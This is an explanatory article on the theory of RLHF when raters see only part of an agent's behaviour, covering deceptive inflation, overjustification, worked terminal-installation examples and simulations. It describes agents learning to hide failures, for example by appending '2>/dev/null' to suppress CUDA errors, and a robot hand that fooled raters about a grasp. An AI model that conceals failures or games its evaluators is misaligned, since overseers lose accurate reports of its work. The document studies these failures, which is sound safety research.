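# Varying what raters can observe: experimental tests of the theory of RLHF under partial observability

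## Training on feedback from raters who see only part of the behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write down a formula for it. Raters compare samples of the system's behaviour, and developers fit a model that predicts the raters' choices. They then train the system to behave in ways that score well on that model. Developers use RLHF on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6 with both RLHF and a variant in which an AI system supplies the feedback, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Paid workers still help to improve the company's models through "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A rater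 may therefore be a person or a language model.

Raters often see only part of the behaviour they judge. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to search the web clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on the answer without seeing the pages it read. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what a system learns from such feedback. They describe two failures: deceptive inflation, in which the system comes to look better than it is, and overjustification, in which it gives up real value to look good.

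### How comparisons become a training signal

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method on simulated robots and Atari video games. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, so that it collects more reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward function. Christiano and colleagues had the software infer one from raters, in a loop of three processes that run side by side:

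1. The policy acts, and the software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the record. A rater watches two clips and marks one as better, or the two as equal. If the rater cannot compare them, the software discards the pair.
2. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. Training adjusts the network until the choices it predicts match the choices raters made. The measure of fit is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives a lower probability to the rater's actual choice.
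3. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward. The new behaviour supplies new clips.

The method needs little of the raters' time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same work, describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons between clips. These took a person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The rater therefore never saw most of the behaviour, and the reward model had to generalise from the clips to the rest. Lang and colleagues study a different problem, in which the rater watches a piece of behaviour but cannot see something important about it.

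To learn values from choices, one needs an assumption about how values produce choices. Write s for a sequence of states of the world over the course of a task, and G(s) for its return, the total value of that sequence by the rater's own standards. The usual assumption, Boltzmann rationality, is that a rater who compares s with s′ prefers s with probability

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

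The positive number β sets how closely a rater's choices follow value. With β = 1, a rater picks at random between equally good sequences, but picks the better one 73% of the time when its value is one unit higher and 95% of the time when it is three units higher. This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings use the same principle to turn a gap in Elo points into the chance that one player beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also included a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the choice is easy.

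The formula can also be used to infer values from choices. If a rater prefers s to s′ in 80% of trials and β = 1, the value of s must exceed that of s′ by about 1.39. Enough comparisons determine the return of every sequence up to a shared additive constant, which does not affect which policy is best. So RLHF can, in principle, still optimise the right objective when a rater who sees everything is quite noisy. Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not err so neatly, and they regard the assumption as optimistic. This strengthens their argument, because the failures in their model occur even with the most convenient kind of noise.

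### What the rater sees and believes

Lang and colleagues then change only what the rater sees. The policy still has access to the full state of the world, but the rater gets just an observation of it. An observation function O maps each possible sequence s to what the rater sees, O(s). Two different sequences may produce identical observations.

A rater who knows that the view is partial has to guess what lies behind it. The rater's belief, B(s′ | o), is the probability the rater gives to sequence s′ after seeing o. The rater's estimate of value is then an average over everything that might have happened, weighted by belief:

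G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), with the sum running over all possible sequences s′.

The rater still cares about the world, not the observations of it. But G_obs has replaced G in the choice formula, and software built for fully informed raters still treats the choices as evidence about G. Lang and colleagues show that, when a given state always produces the same observation, the software learns G_obs (again up to a constant) from unlimited comparisons.

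Gathering more feedback does not fix the errors that arise when raters see only part of the behaviour. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but a fact that raters never see is missing from all of them. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, made this distinction in an interview with Daniel Filan on episode 33 of the podcast AXRP. He said that Boltzmann rationality covers noise in how raters weigh the things they consider, while partial observability covers which things they consider at all.

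The true return of a policy π, J(π), is the average of G(s) over the sequences that π produces. Its apparent return, J_obs(π), is the average of G_obs(s) over the same sequences. RLHF on partial observations selects for a high J_obs, although people want a high J.

For a single sequence, the rater's mistake can go in either direction:

E+(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E-(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

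E+ is the overestimation error, the amount by which the rater puts the value too high. E- is the underestimation error, the amount by which the rater puts it too low. At most one of them is above zero for any given sequence. Averaging each over the sequences a policy produces gives E+(π) and E-(π), and it follows directly that

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E+(π) − E-(π).

A policy can therefore look better relative to its true worth only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls.

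Both errors disappear if the rater sees the full state and reads it correctly. If the rater knew exactly which policy was at work and reasoned perfectly about its likely effects, the averages J_obs and J would also be equal, even if the rater saw nothing, because they could calculate the policy's average value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. In their main model, the rater's way of forming beliefs stays fixed while training changes the policy, so a belief that was accurate about the initial policy can be badly wrong about the final one.

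### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Both definitions compare a policy π with a reference policy, π_ref.

**Deceptive inflation** (Definition 4.3): π exhibits deceptive inflation relative to π_ref if E+(π) > E+(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).

**Overjustification** (Definition 4.4): π exhibits overjustification relative to π_ref if E-(π) < E-(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

Emmons illustrated deceptive inflation with a childhood memory of sweeping dirt under the furniture when his parents told him to clean the house. An example with invented numbers shows how ratings could teach this behaviour. A child has an hour to clean a filthy floor. Honest work leaves one corner visibly dirty, and the parents judge the result correctly. Sweeping the dirt under the sofa makes the floor look spotless. The parents value a truly clean floor at 10 and a floor with dirt hidden under the sofa at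 3. They have seen spotless floors before, on days when there was little dirt and an hour was enough, so when they see one now they think there is an 80% chance that the child cleaned honestly and a 20% chance that the dirt is under the sofa. They therefore estimate the floor's value at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could cover the past week's work in fifteen minutes and use the rest of the hour to decide what to do next, but spends the whole hour on the past week instead. The adviser ends up better informed, but the meeting is worse. Suppose that after the short report the adviser would underrate the week by three units, and that losing the planning time makes the meeting two units worse.

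| Behaviour | True value (G) | Rater's estimate (G_obs) | E+ | E- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child cleans honestly, one corner still dirty | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Child sweeps the dirt under the sofa | 3 | 8.6 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Student reports briefly, then plans | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Student reports for the whole hour | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the behaviour with the lower true value gets the higher estimate, so training on the estimates would select it. This ranking depends on what the raters believe. If the parents think there is only a 60% chance that a spotless floor was cleaned honestly, their estimate for it drops to 7.2, which is lower than their estimate for leaving a dirty corner visible.

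Overjustification is the stranger of the two failures because correcting an underestimate is normally good. It counts as a failure only when the true return also falls. Lang and colleagues took the name from psychology, where the overjustification effect is a loss of inner motivation once someone comes to depend on an outside reward. Filan, the interviewer, likened it to costly signalling in economics, in which people give something up to prove something true about themselves. Emmons replied that here the rater bears the loss, since the policy's own score goes up. He declined to call overjustification a new danger, describing it instead as a tension between wanting good work and wanting good information about the work. He also saw something hopeful in training that rewards telling the rater about real successes.

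Neither definition requires intent. Emmons told Filan that he and his co-authors deliberately left the policy's internal processes out of the definitions, and had in mind a policy that finds its behaviour by trial and error. For example, a robot might open a refrigerator door, and a rater might for some odd reason conclude that it has cleaned the house. If that conclusion leads the rater to approve, training will reinforce opening the door. The robot needs no plan to mislead and no model of the rater's mind. Experimenters can therefore test for either failure using only behaviour and ratings, but a positive result doesn't show whether the system meant to deceive anyone.

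Lang and colleagues use the policy with the highest J as the reference policy. That policy may itself leave the rater with some false beliefs, and a policy that causes fewer of them does not count as deceptive. This choice of reference also lets them prove that a policy that maximises J_obs but not J must show at least one of the two failures, provided the best policy by J does not also maximise J_obs. Emmons said that they had considered letting readers choose any reference policy, but decided against it because the choice changes so much what the definitions mean. He believed that the theorem would no longer hold with an arbitrary reference policy, though he would have wanted to check before publishing the claim.

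Experimenters seldom know the best policy for a realistic task. If they compare a trained model with its untrained version instead, the model could meet the literal conditions of Definition 4.3 even though training had made it more useful. This would happen if training improved the model's real and apparent performance but also increased the rater's overestimation.

### The robot hand of 2017

One case of raters misreading what they saw dates from the start of modern RLHF. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, had learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, and so appeared to raters to be holding it. Because this produced much the same observation as a real grasp, the raters believed it was one, and the reward model learned to reward the appearance of grasping.

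To remedy this, the developers drew thick white lines into the scene so that raters could judge depth. This changed the observation function but not the task's goal. OpenAI wrote that the lines addressed the problem, but published no comparison in its post of hands trained with and without them. The episode is therefore an anecdote rather than a controlled test, though it is a small version of the experiment that the theory calls for.

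Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use the same robot hand as an example of a false belief and propose a different remedy. If developers knew that a rater believed the robot was gripping the ball, they could interpret the positive feedback as approval of gripping the ball and train for that. The difficulty is knowing what the rater believes. Lang and Forré doubt that people assign probabilities to whole histories of the world, as they do in the 2024 model. They think it more realistic that people form beliefs about a few features that matter to them, such as whether the hand has the ball, and add up the features' values, weighting each by how strongly they believe it is present.

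They also distinguish failing to see from failing to understand. A rater may see every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct. Adding the missing depth cue to a picture would not help this rater, but telling them whether the proof is correct would. Giving raters more to look at may therefore leave their beliefs just as wrong, so a failure that persists in such an experiment is not necessarily evidence against the theory.

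In the theory, the observation function affects training only through the rater's estimate of value. A direct test would keep the task, starting policy, rater and training method the same, and let the rater see the outcome in only one of two conditions. If hidden outcomes cause deceptive inflation and overjustification, changing only what raters see should change how much of each the trained policy shows, and training with a rater who sees and understands everything should produce neither.

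## What the theory predicts and what could refute it

Lang and colleagues presented their theorem on the two failures at NeurIPS 2024. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and no experiment could overturn it, but experiments can test whether its conditions hold for real raters and real training. They can also measure what the theorem doesn't determine, namely which failure occurs, in which parts of a task, and how large it is. The paper has two small examples about an AI agent that installs software, and their exact numbers lead to sharper predictions than the theorem alone.

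### Theorem 4.5 and its proof

Let π* be a policy that maximizes the true return J. Let π_obs be a policy that standard RLHF would select after unlimited comparisons by a rater with a partial view.

**Theorem 4.5.** Suppose that any given state of the world always produces the same observation, that π* is not among the policies RLHF would select, and that π_obs is not among the truly best policies. Then π_obs exhibits deceptive inflation relative to π*, overjustification relative to π*, or both.

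Because a given state always produces the same observation, RLHF selects the policies with the highest apparent return J_obs. The theory's other predictions follow from the identity J_obs = J + E+ − E−.

1. π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J. The gap between apparent and true return, J_obs − J, is therefore larger for π_obs.
2. That gap equals E+ − E-, so E+ − E- is also larger for π_obs. Rearranging gives

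   [E+(π_obs) − E+(π*)] + [E-(π*) − E-(π_obs)] > 0.

3. Two numbers with a positive sum cannot both be zero or negative. Either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen.
4. If overestimation has risen, π_obs meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If underestimation has fallen, π_obs meets the definition of overjustification, because its J is also lower.

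The sum in step 2 equals the gain in apparent return plus the loss in true return. The changes in the rater's two errors must therefore add up to more than the loss in true return, though the theorem doesn't determine how much of the total comes from overestimation and how much from underestimation.

The condition that RLHF would not select π* rules out ties. Suppose that a good job worth 5 and a shoddy one worth 3 look identical, and that the rater always assumes the job is good. Both then appear to be worth 5, so training may select either. If it selects the shoddy job, overestimation rises by 2, but J_obs does not rise, and there was no underestimation to reduce. Neither definition applies, even though the policy is worse than the best one. This example shows that the theorem needs the condition, which the restatement in the paper's appendix omits.

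### Where the premises can fail

The inequality requires neither RLHF nor a perfect policy. Lang and colleagues prove it as a lemma about any two policies. If one has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the other, it must show at least one of the two failures relative to the other. Emmons told Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that he expected the same trade-off in any process that maximises how good a person believes the world to be, though he wanted to double-check the mathematics. The lemma supports his expectation. People who keep whichever of several systems looks best could end up with either failure, even without a reward model.

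An experimenter can also use the lemma without knowing the best policy. The experimenter can train one policy with raters who see the outcome and another with raters who don't, then score both under the restricted view. If the policy trained without outcomes has the higher J_obs and the lower J, it must show at least one failure relative to the other policy. If it scores higher on both measures or lower on both, the lemma doesn't apply.

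RLHF has to produce a policy with a high J_obs before any of this applies to it, and that depends on several assumptions about raters and training:

- A given state always produces the same observation. When observations are partly random, the derivation that RLHF learns G_obs no longer works, although the lemma still holds.
- Raters form beliefs and choose between samples in the way the model assumes.
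- There are enough comparisons to reveal how often raters would prefer any sequence to any other.
- The reward model can give any value to a whole sequence. A model that adds up scores for separate moments, like the one Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017, may be unable to represent G_obs exactly.
- Training finds a policy that maximises the learned reward. Emmons said that the paper takes this for granted and does not analyse how training would get there.

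Real training can break any of these assumptions. For example, if a policy never tries a way of hiding its errors, training cannot reinforce that behaviour, and the absence of deceptive inflation would not show whether raters can be fooled. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but implicitly fits the same mistaken values.

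Changing how raters choose would not always help either. In one of the paper's examples, a policy can take action a, b or c, and c is truly the best. Actions b and c look the same when they succeed, but c occasionally fails and leads to the outcome of a, which looks different. Because raters cannot tell the successful outcomes of b and c apart, the reward model has to give them the same score. If that score is higher than the score for a, training selects b, which never leads to a's outcome. If it is lower, training selects a. Unless the scores are tied, training never selects c, whatever rule the raters follow, so separating b from c requires changing what raters see.

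To establish either failure, an experimenter has to compare policies and measure true return as well as the rater's error, because a gap between ratings and true value is not enough. Suppose that action a is worth 10 when it works but usually ends in a visible disaster, while b looks like a successful a and is reliably worth 6. A rater who sees that successful-looking result and thinks a and b are equally likely to have produced it will estimate its value at 8. Training may select b, and b may well be the best choice, even though the rater overestimates its value by 2. Lang and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which the selected action is better than it looks but still not the best, because the best action looks like a terrible one.

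### Hiding a failed installation

In the first installation example, an agent can use a terminal to install Nvidia graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics processors. The rater reads a log of the commands' output. If the agent adds `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command, the terminal discards any error messages. A successful installation produces a success message either way.

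The rater values the drivers at 1 and a working copy of CUDA at a further 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts an additional r. With r = 1, once the drivers are installed, the total is 11 for success, 1 for not trying to install CUDA, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one.

Stopping and hiding a failure produce the same log, which confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Let h be the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see this log. Their estimate of its value is

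(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

If the installation succeeds half the time and the rater's suspicion is 0.5, the three sensible policies compare as follows.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return (J) | Apparent return (J_obs) | E+ | E- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

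This rater values a silent log at −2 and an open failure at −4. Hiding errors therefore raises the apparent return by 1. It also lowers the true return by 0.5, so overestimation increases by 1.5. RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is a case of deceptive inflation. A rater with a full view would value a hidden failure at −5 and an open one at −4, so training would select the open installation.

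The two ways of trying CUDA differ only when it fails, so the chance of success does not affect the choice between them. Hiding looks better if the silent log is worth more than −4 to the rater, which means

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, or h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the switch happens when suspicion reaches 5/6, or about 83%. With r = 5, meaning the rater minds hidden failures more, it happens at 50%. A rater who dislikes hiding more can therefore deter it with less suspicion.

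Below the threshold, changing the rater's suspicion doesn't change what the policy does. The true loss stays at 0.5, while the overestimation error falls from 3 with no suspicion to 0.5 just below the threshold. Above the threshold, the overestimation error drops to zero because the policy installs openly. An experimenter who recorded only how often the agent hid errors could raise suspicion from 20% to 70%, see no change, and wrongly conclude that raters' beliefs don't matter.

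The result changes if CUDA is unlikely to install. An attempt gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above one third. At a chance of 0.1, the agent should stop after installing the drivers.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return (J) | J_obs at suspicion 0.5 | J_obs at suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
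| Try CUDA and show any error | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.86 |

At a suspicion of 0.5, RLHF again selects the policy that hides errors. At 0.9 it selects an open attempt that will probably fail. The attempt isn't worth making to get CUDA, but it proves that the agent isn't hiding a failure. Compared with stopping, it reduces underestimation from 5.4 to zero but lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5, so it is overjustification. No level of suspicion makes training select the right policy, which is to stop, because stopping always produces the suspicious log, whereas hiding errors produces it only when CUDA fails and otherwise ends in a visible success.

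The two labels can apply to the same behaviour. Lang and colleagues describe the hiding policy at a suspicion of 0.5 as deceptive inflation, and its overestimation error is 2.7, compared with zero for stopping. But the rater underestimates stopping by 3 and never underestimates the hiding policy, which also has a lower true return than stopping. Hiding errors therefore also meets the definition of overjustification (Definition 4.4), although it shows the rater nothing useful. An experimenter who reports overjustification should also report whether the policy gave the rater any new evidence.

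Filan also raised the problem that a rater's beliefs may turn out to be wrong because of how they affect training. A rater who thinks deception very likely may cause training to produce an honest policy that overjustifies, while a rater who thinks it very unlikely may cause training to produce a deceptive one. Emmons replied that he and his co-authors had thought about this as "strategically choosing B", which means choosing how the rater forms beliefs based on the policy that would result.

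In the CUDA example, one can work out which of the rater's beliefs would remain accurate after further training. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1 and the rater correctly believes that the agent always stops. Suspicion is then zero, so further training would favour hiding errors. Once the agent hides them, every silent log comes from a hidden failure, and an accurate rater's suspicion rises to 1. Training then favours the open attempt, which never produces a silent log and so never gives the rater a reason to become less suspicious. Training therefore settles on the open attempt, even though it is wasteful. With a chance of success of 0.5, training also settles on an open attempt, which is the right choice in that case.

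### Proving a success the rater would rather not see

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as skipping it. The agent can add the `--verbose` flag, which makes a successful installation visible but fills the log with output the rater dislikes.

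Value is measured from the point where Python is already installed. Installing NumPy adds 5 if it succeeds quietly, adds 5 − r if it succeeds with a verbose log, and subtracts 1 if it fails. The rater's trust, t, is the probability they assign to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. The returns below assume a success probability of 0.5 and r = 1.

| Policy after installing Python | True return (J) | Apparent return (J_obs) | J_obs at t = 0.1 | J_obs at t = 0.9 |
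|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 5t | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | 2.5t − 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The verbose policy looks better than skipping when 1.5 > 5t, so training selects it when trust is below 0.3. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 0.5 units of real value to remove the rater's underestimate of the quiet policy, which averages 2.25 at a trust of 0.1. Above 0.3, training selects skipping, because the agent can get credit for a quiet success without risking a visible failure, and the loss of real value rises to 2.

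In this example, a trusting rater does four times as much damage as a suspicious one. Neither leads the agent to install quietly, which is the best policy, because a quiet installation never looks better to the rater than skipping the installation. It produces the same empty log when it succeeds and an error when it fails. Instructing raters to be more or less trusting could change which mistake the agent makes but could not prevent the agent from making one. Logging successes as briefly as failures would prevent the mistake.

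Skipping at high trust is another case where both labels apply. At t = 0.9, the rater overestimates the return from skipping by 4.5 and underestimates the return from the quiet policy by 0.25 on average. Skipping removes that underestimation but lowers the true return. Lang and colleagues label skipping as both failures in their results table, but only as deceptive inflation in the appendix text.

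### Five testable predictions

The theorem and examples lead to five testable predictions. Some follow from proofs within the model, while others hold only in particular examples.

1. **Raters who see and understand everything produce neither failure.** Within the model this is proved, because a full view leaves both errors at zero. If the policy still came to look better than it was, some other cause would have to explain it, such as a poor reward model, too few comparisons or a rater who sees the evidence but misreads it. This would not contradict the algebra, but it would show that hidden outcomes are not the whole explanation.

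2. **Inflation is confined to what the rater cannot see.** A rater can misjudge a sequence only if another sequence looks the same and has a different value, provided that they give no weight to explanations the evidence rules out. That much is proved. It does not follow that a trained language model will behave well in every visible part of a task, since a neural network may carry a habit from one situation into another. Overjustification, too, may appear in full view, as the verbose log does. Inflation would count against the prediction if it grew as much on outcomes raters could check and understand as on outcomes they could not.

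3. **Behaviour switches at a threshold of belief.** This is proved for both examples, and an artificial rater largely reproduces the thresholds in simulation. For a fixed policy, J_obs changes along a straight line as the probability behind the rater's estimate changes. With a limited set of policies, the one with the highest J_obs can change only where two lines cross. The locations depend on invented values, so nobody should expect real agents to start hiding errors at a suspicion of exactly 5/6. In practice, differences between raters and incomplete training would probably blur the switch into a slope.

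4. **More suspicion turns inflation into overjustification.** This is proved for the CUDA example when success is unlikely, and the same happens in the NumPy example when trust falls below 0.3. It is not a general law. When CUDA has a success chance of 0.5, more suspicion leads to the right policy instead. To find the effect, an experimenter would need a task in which good behaviour looks suspicious and the agent can pay to clear itself. Emmons agreed with Filan that one can see overjustification as a tax on caution. Evidence of it from language models is still thin.

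5. **The gap disappears if the rater knows the policy and reasons ideally.** The proof by Lang and colleagues covers random observations too. An ideal rater gives each log the average value of the runs in which that policy would produce it. Averaging over all the logs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the policy's true average. In the NumPy example, a rater who knew that the agent always installed quietly would value a silent log at 5, and a rater who knew that it always skipped would value the same log at 0. The policies would then appear to be worth 2 and 0, as they truly are. That telling real raters something about the policy would narrow the gap is only a suggestion, because they might not know how to use the information.

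The fifth prediction requires more than well-calibrated beliefs about agents in general. Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. A rater may know how often such robots do the job and still be unable to tell whether a particular run went well. The robot can give the rater evidence by coming out with a clean porcelain plate, but this wastes time and risks breaking the plate. Accurate beliefs about the average robot therefore don't remove the incentive to spend effort on proof.

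The model also covers behaviour that hides bad luck. Suppose an agent sometimes starts in a state worth −10 and can then take a detour worth 1 that reveals the bad start. If it goes straight to the end instead, the rater cannot tell whether it started there or in a harmless state worth 1. With even odds, the rater estimates the direct run at −4.5, although it is really worth −10, and correctly estimates the run with the detour at −9. RLHF therefore favours skipping the detour. If the signs are reversed, so that the start is worth 10 and the detour is worth −1, RLHF favours taking the detour to reveal good luck. An experiment that looks only for hidden mistakes would miss both effects.

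All five predictions become hard to refute if researchers infer the rater's belief from the result. The model allows almost any belief, rational or not, so researchers can always say the rater was trusting if the agent hides errors and suspicious if it doesn't. To make the threshold predictions easier to refute, experimenters need to measure what raters believe about ambiguous results before training, and ideally again at the end. They also need to measure how much raters value each outcome when they know what happened. Emmons said in 2024 that basic empirical work was still needed to find out how common these failures are and whether known cases of deception can be traced to partial observability or have some other cause.

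### Why a better view can make behaviour worse

The model guarantees that training selects the right policy when the rater sees everything, but it does not guarantee that each additional piece of information brings training closer to that policy. The NumPy example shows this if the agent can no longer use the verbose flag and can only install quietly or skip. Installing has a true value of 2 and skipping has a true value of 0. Which option training selects depends on which results the log records. Below, t is again the rater's trust that a silent log means success, and f is the probability they give to a failed attempt when only successes leave a message.

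| What the log records | How installing looks | How skipping looks | What RLHF selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither result | Same as skipping | Same as installing | Either, as they tie |
| Failures only | 2.5t − 0.5 | 5t | Skipping |
| Successes only | 2.5 − 0.5f | −f | Installing |
| Both results | 2 | 0 | Installing |

If the log records neither result, the rater sees the same thing whatever the agent does, so the feedback favors neither option. An agent that picked at random would have an average true return of 1. Adding error messages gives the rater accurate new information, but at every level of trust it makes skipping look strictly better than trying. The agent learns to skip, and its true return falls to zero. If the log also records successes, the agent learns to try, which is the right choice.

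Revealing failures while hiding successes does the damage, because the added information never makes an attempt look better than doing nothing and sometimes makes it look worse. Revealing only successes has the opposite effect and is enough to fix this example. So if an experimenter gave raters error reports and the agent became less useful, that result would not refute the theory. When raters see some but not all of what happened, the theory makes a definite prediction only if the experimenter knows which outcomes still look the same to raters and what raters believe when they see them.

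## Simulations with an artificial rater

Lang and colleagues also simulated their two installation examples. They replaced the rater with a formula, trained a reward model on the choices it produced, and checked whether the resulting agent behaved as their algebra predicted. They then tried a modified form of RLHF that accounts for the rater's limited view.

### A rater built from the theory

The artificial rater consists of a value for each sequence of states, a table of beliefs about what lies behind each log, and the Boltzmann formula that turns estimated values into choices. Each simulation had four steps:

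1. Calculate, for every pair of different state sequences, the exact probability that the rater would prefer one to the other. The CUDA example has eight possible sequences, which make 28 pairs.
2. Fit a reward model to these probabilities by logistic regression. The model is a list with one number for each state, and it values a sequence by adding up the numbers of its states. Training went through 13.5 shuffled copies of the 28 pairs 300 times, for a total of 113,400 updates.
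3. Find the best policy for the learned rewards by value iteration, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.
4. Calculate the policy's overestimation and underestimation errors from the true values, which the experimenters know because they chose them.

For their main comparison, they repeated the training 10 times in each setting and got the same policy every time.

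This set-up leaves out most of what makes RLHF difficult in practice. It uses exact probabilities in place of unlimited comparisons, and value iteration considers every action, so it cannot miss a way of hiding errors. The rater is also programmed to behave as the theory assumes. Agreement between simulation and theory therefore confirms that the algebra is right and that the learning procedure finds the predicted policy, but it is not evidence about how people or language models judge what they cannot see.

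The simulations varied the rater's belief, the penalties and the chance that an installation succeeds. They did not vary the observation function, so each command left the same trace in the log throughout. They also did not include a rater who saw everything, so only the proof supports the claim that a full view prevents both failures.

### Where the agent switches

Lang and colleagues tested the predicted thresholds by fixing the chance of success at 0.5 and varying both the penalty r and the rater's belief. In the CUDA example, the simulated agent stopped hiding errors exactly at the predicted threshold, 5 / (5 + r). These simulations could not show suspicion turning deceptive inflation into overjustification, because that happens only when the installation is unlikely to succeed.

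In the NumPy example, the theory predicts that the agent will switch from the verbose log to skipping NumPy at a trust of 0.4 − 0.1r. Most results matched this, but in four settings the agent used the verbose log where the theory predicted skipping.

The authors do not explain these four mismatches, but the form of the reward model, which assigns a reward to each state, probably accounts for them. When the agent installs Python and stops, the rater gives it some credit for a NumPy installation that may have succeeded silently. The reward model can only attach this credit to the state "Python installed", because the other states in the run also occur when the agent does nothing. But a run in which NumPy visibly fails also passes through "Python installed", and the rater gives that run no such credit. No set of state rewards can match both judgements, so the fitted model compromises by giving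 too little credit for skipping NumPy and too much for a visible failure. Both errors make attempting to install NumPy more attractive, which is the direction of all four mismatches.

The CUDA example avoids this problem because it assumes, for simplicity, that the rater is equally suspicious of an empty log and of a log that confirms only the drivers. A list of state rewards can then reproduce the rater's estimates exactly. If the rater were more suspicious of one log than the other, the CUDA results might not have matched the formula as closely either. The point at which an agent switches therefore depends on both what the rater believes and what the reward model can represent.

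### Accounting for what the rater could not see

When a rater likes a silent log that conceals a failure, standard RLHF credits the hiding of the failure. Lang and colleagues propose a correction for cases where the developers know the rater's beliefs. The corrected learner starts with a guess at the rewards and calculates how a rater with those values and the known beliefs would judge each log. It then adjusts the rewards until the predicted choices match the real ones. This divides the credit for a silent log among the events that the rater thinks could have caused it.

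The authors compared the standard and corrected learners in four settings, each with a penalty of 1. They reported the policies and errors below. The returns follow from the values in the two examples.

| Setting | Learner | Policy | E+ | E- | J | J_obs | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Standard | Hide errors | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | Deceptive inflation |
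| | Corrected | Hide errors | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA, success 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Standard | Install openly | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | Overjustification |
| | Corrected | Stop after drivers | 0 | 5.4 | 1 | −4.4 | None |
| NumPy, success 0.5, trust 0.9 | Standard | Skip NumPy | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | Both |
| | Corrected | Install quietly | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.75 | None |
| NumPy, success 0.5, trust 0.1 | Standard | Verbose log | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Overjustification |
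| | Corrected | Install quietly | 0 | 2.25 | 2 | −0.25 | None |

The standard learner never found the best policy, while the corrected learner found it in three of the four settings. In those three, the true return rose but the apparent return fell. A developer who tested the correction by having the same rater score the new agent would therefore conclude that the correction had made the agent worse. The correction changes what the learner infers from the ratings, but the rater still cannot see what happened. In the second CUDA setting, the rater judged the agent accurately before the correction but underestimated it by 5.4 afterwards.

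### What the choices leave undecided

The correction failed in the remaining setting because the rater's choices did not contain enough information. A theorem gives the exact limit on what any learner can infer from those choices, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs.

**Theorem 5.2.** Let G be the true return function, and let the rater choose by the Boltzmann formula applied to estimated returns. Another return function G̃ predicts exactly the same choices if and only if

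G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ lies in ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**.

Here **B** is the table of the rater's beliefs, written as a matrix that turns the returns of all sequences into the rater's estimate for each log. Its kernel, ker **B**, contains every change to the returns that leaves all those estimates the same, because the gains and losses cancel out in the rater's average. The image im **Γ** contains the return functions obtained by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call their overlap the ambiguity. If ker **B** and im **Γ** share only zero, the choices determine the return function up to a constant.

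In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both kinds of success are really worth 11, but a learner can infer only their average, weighted by the rater's belief, from the rater's choices. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, the learner could conclude that success is worth 12 with errors suppressed and 10 without. With a 50% chance of success, hiding errors would appear to be worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.5, and installing openly 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. The learner would choose to hide errors even though it had modelled the rater perfectly.

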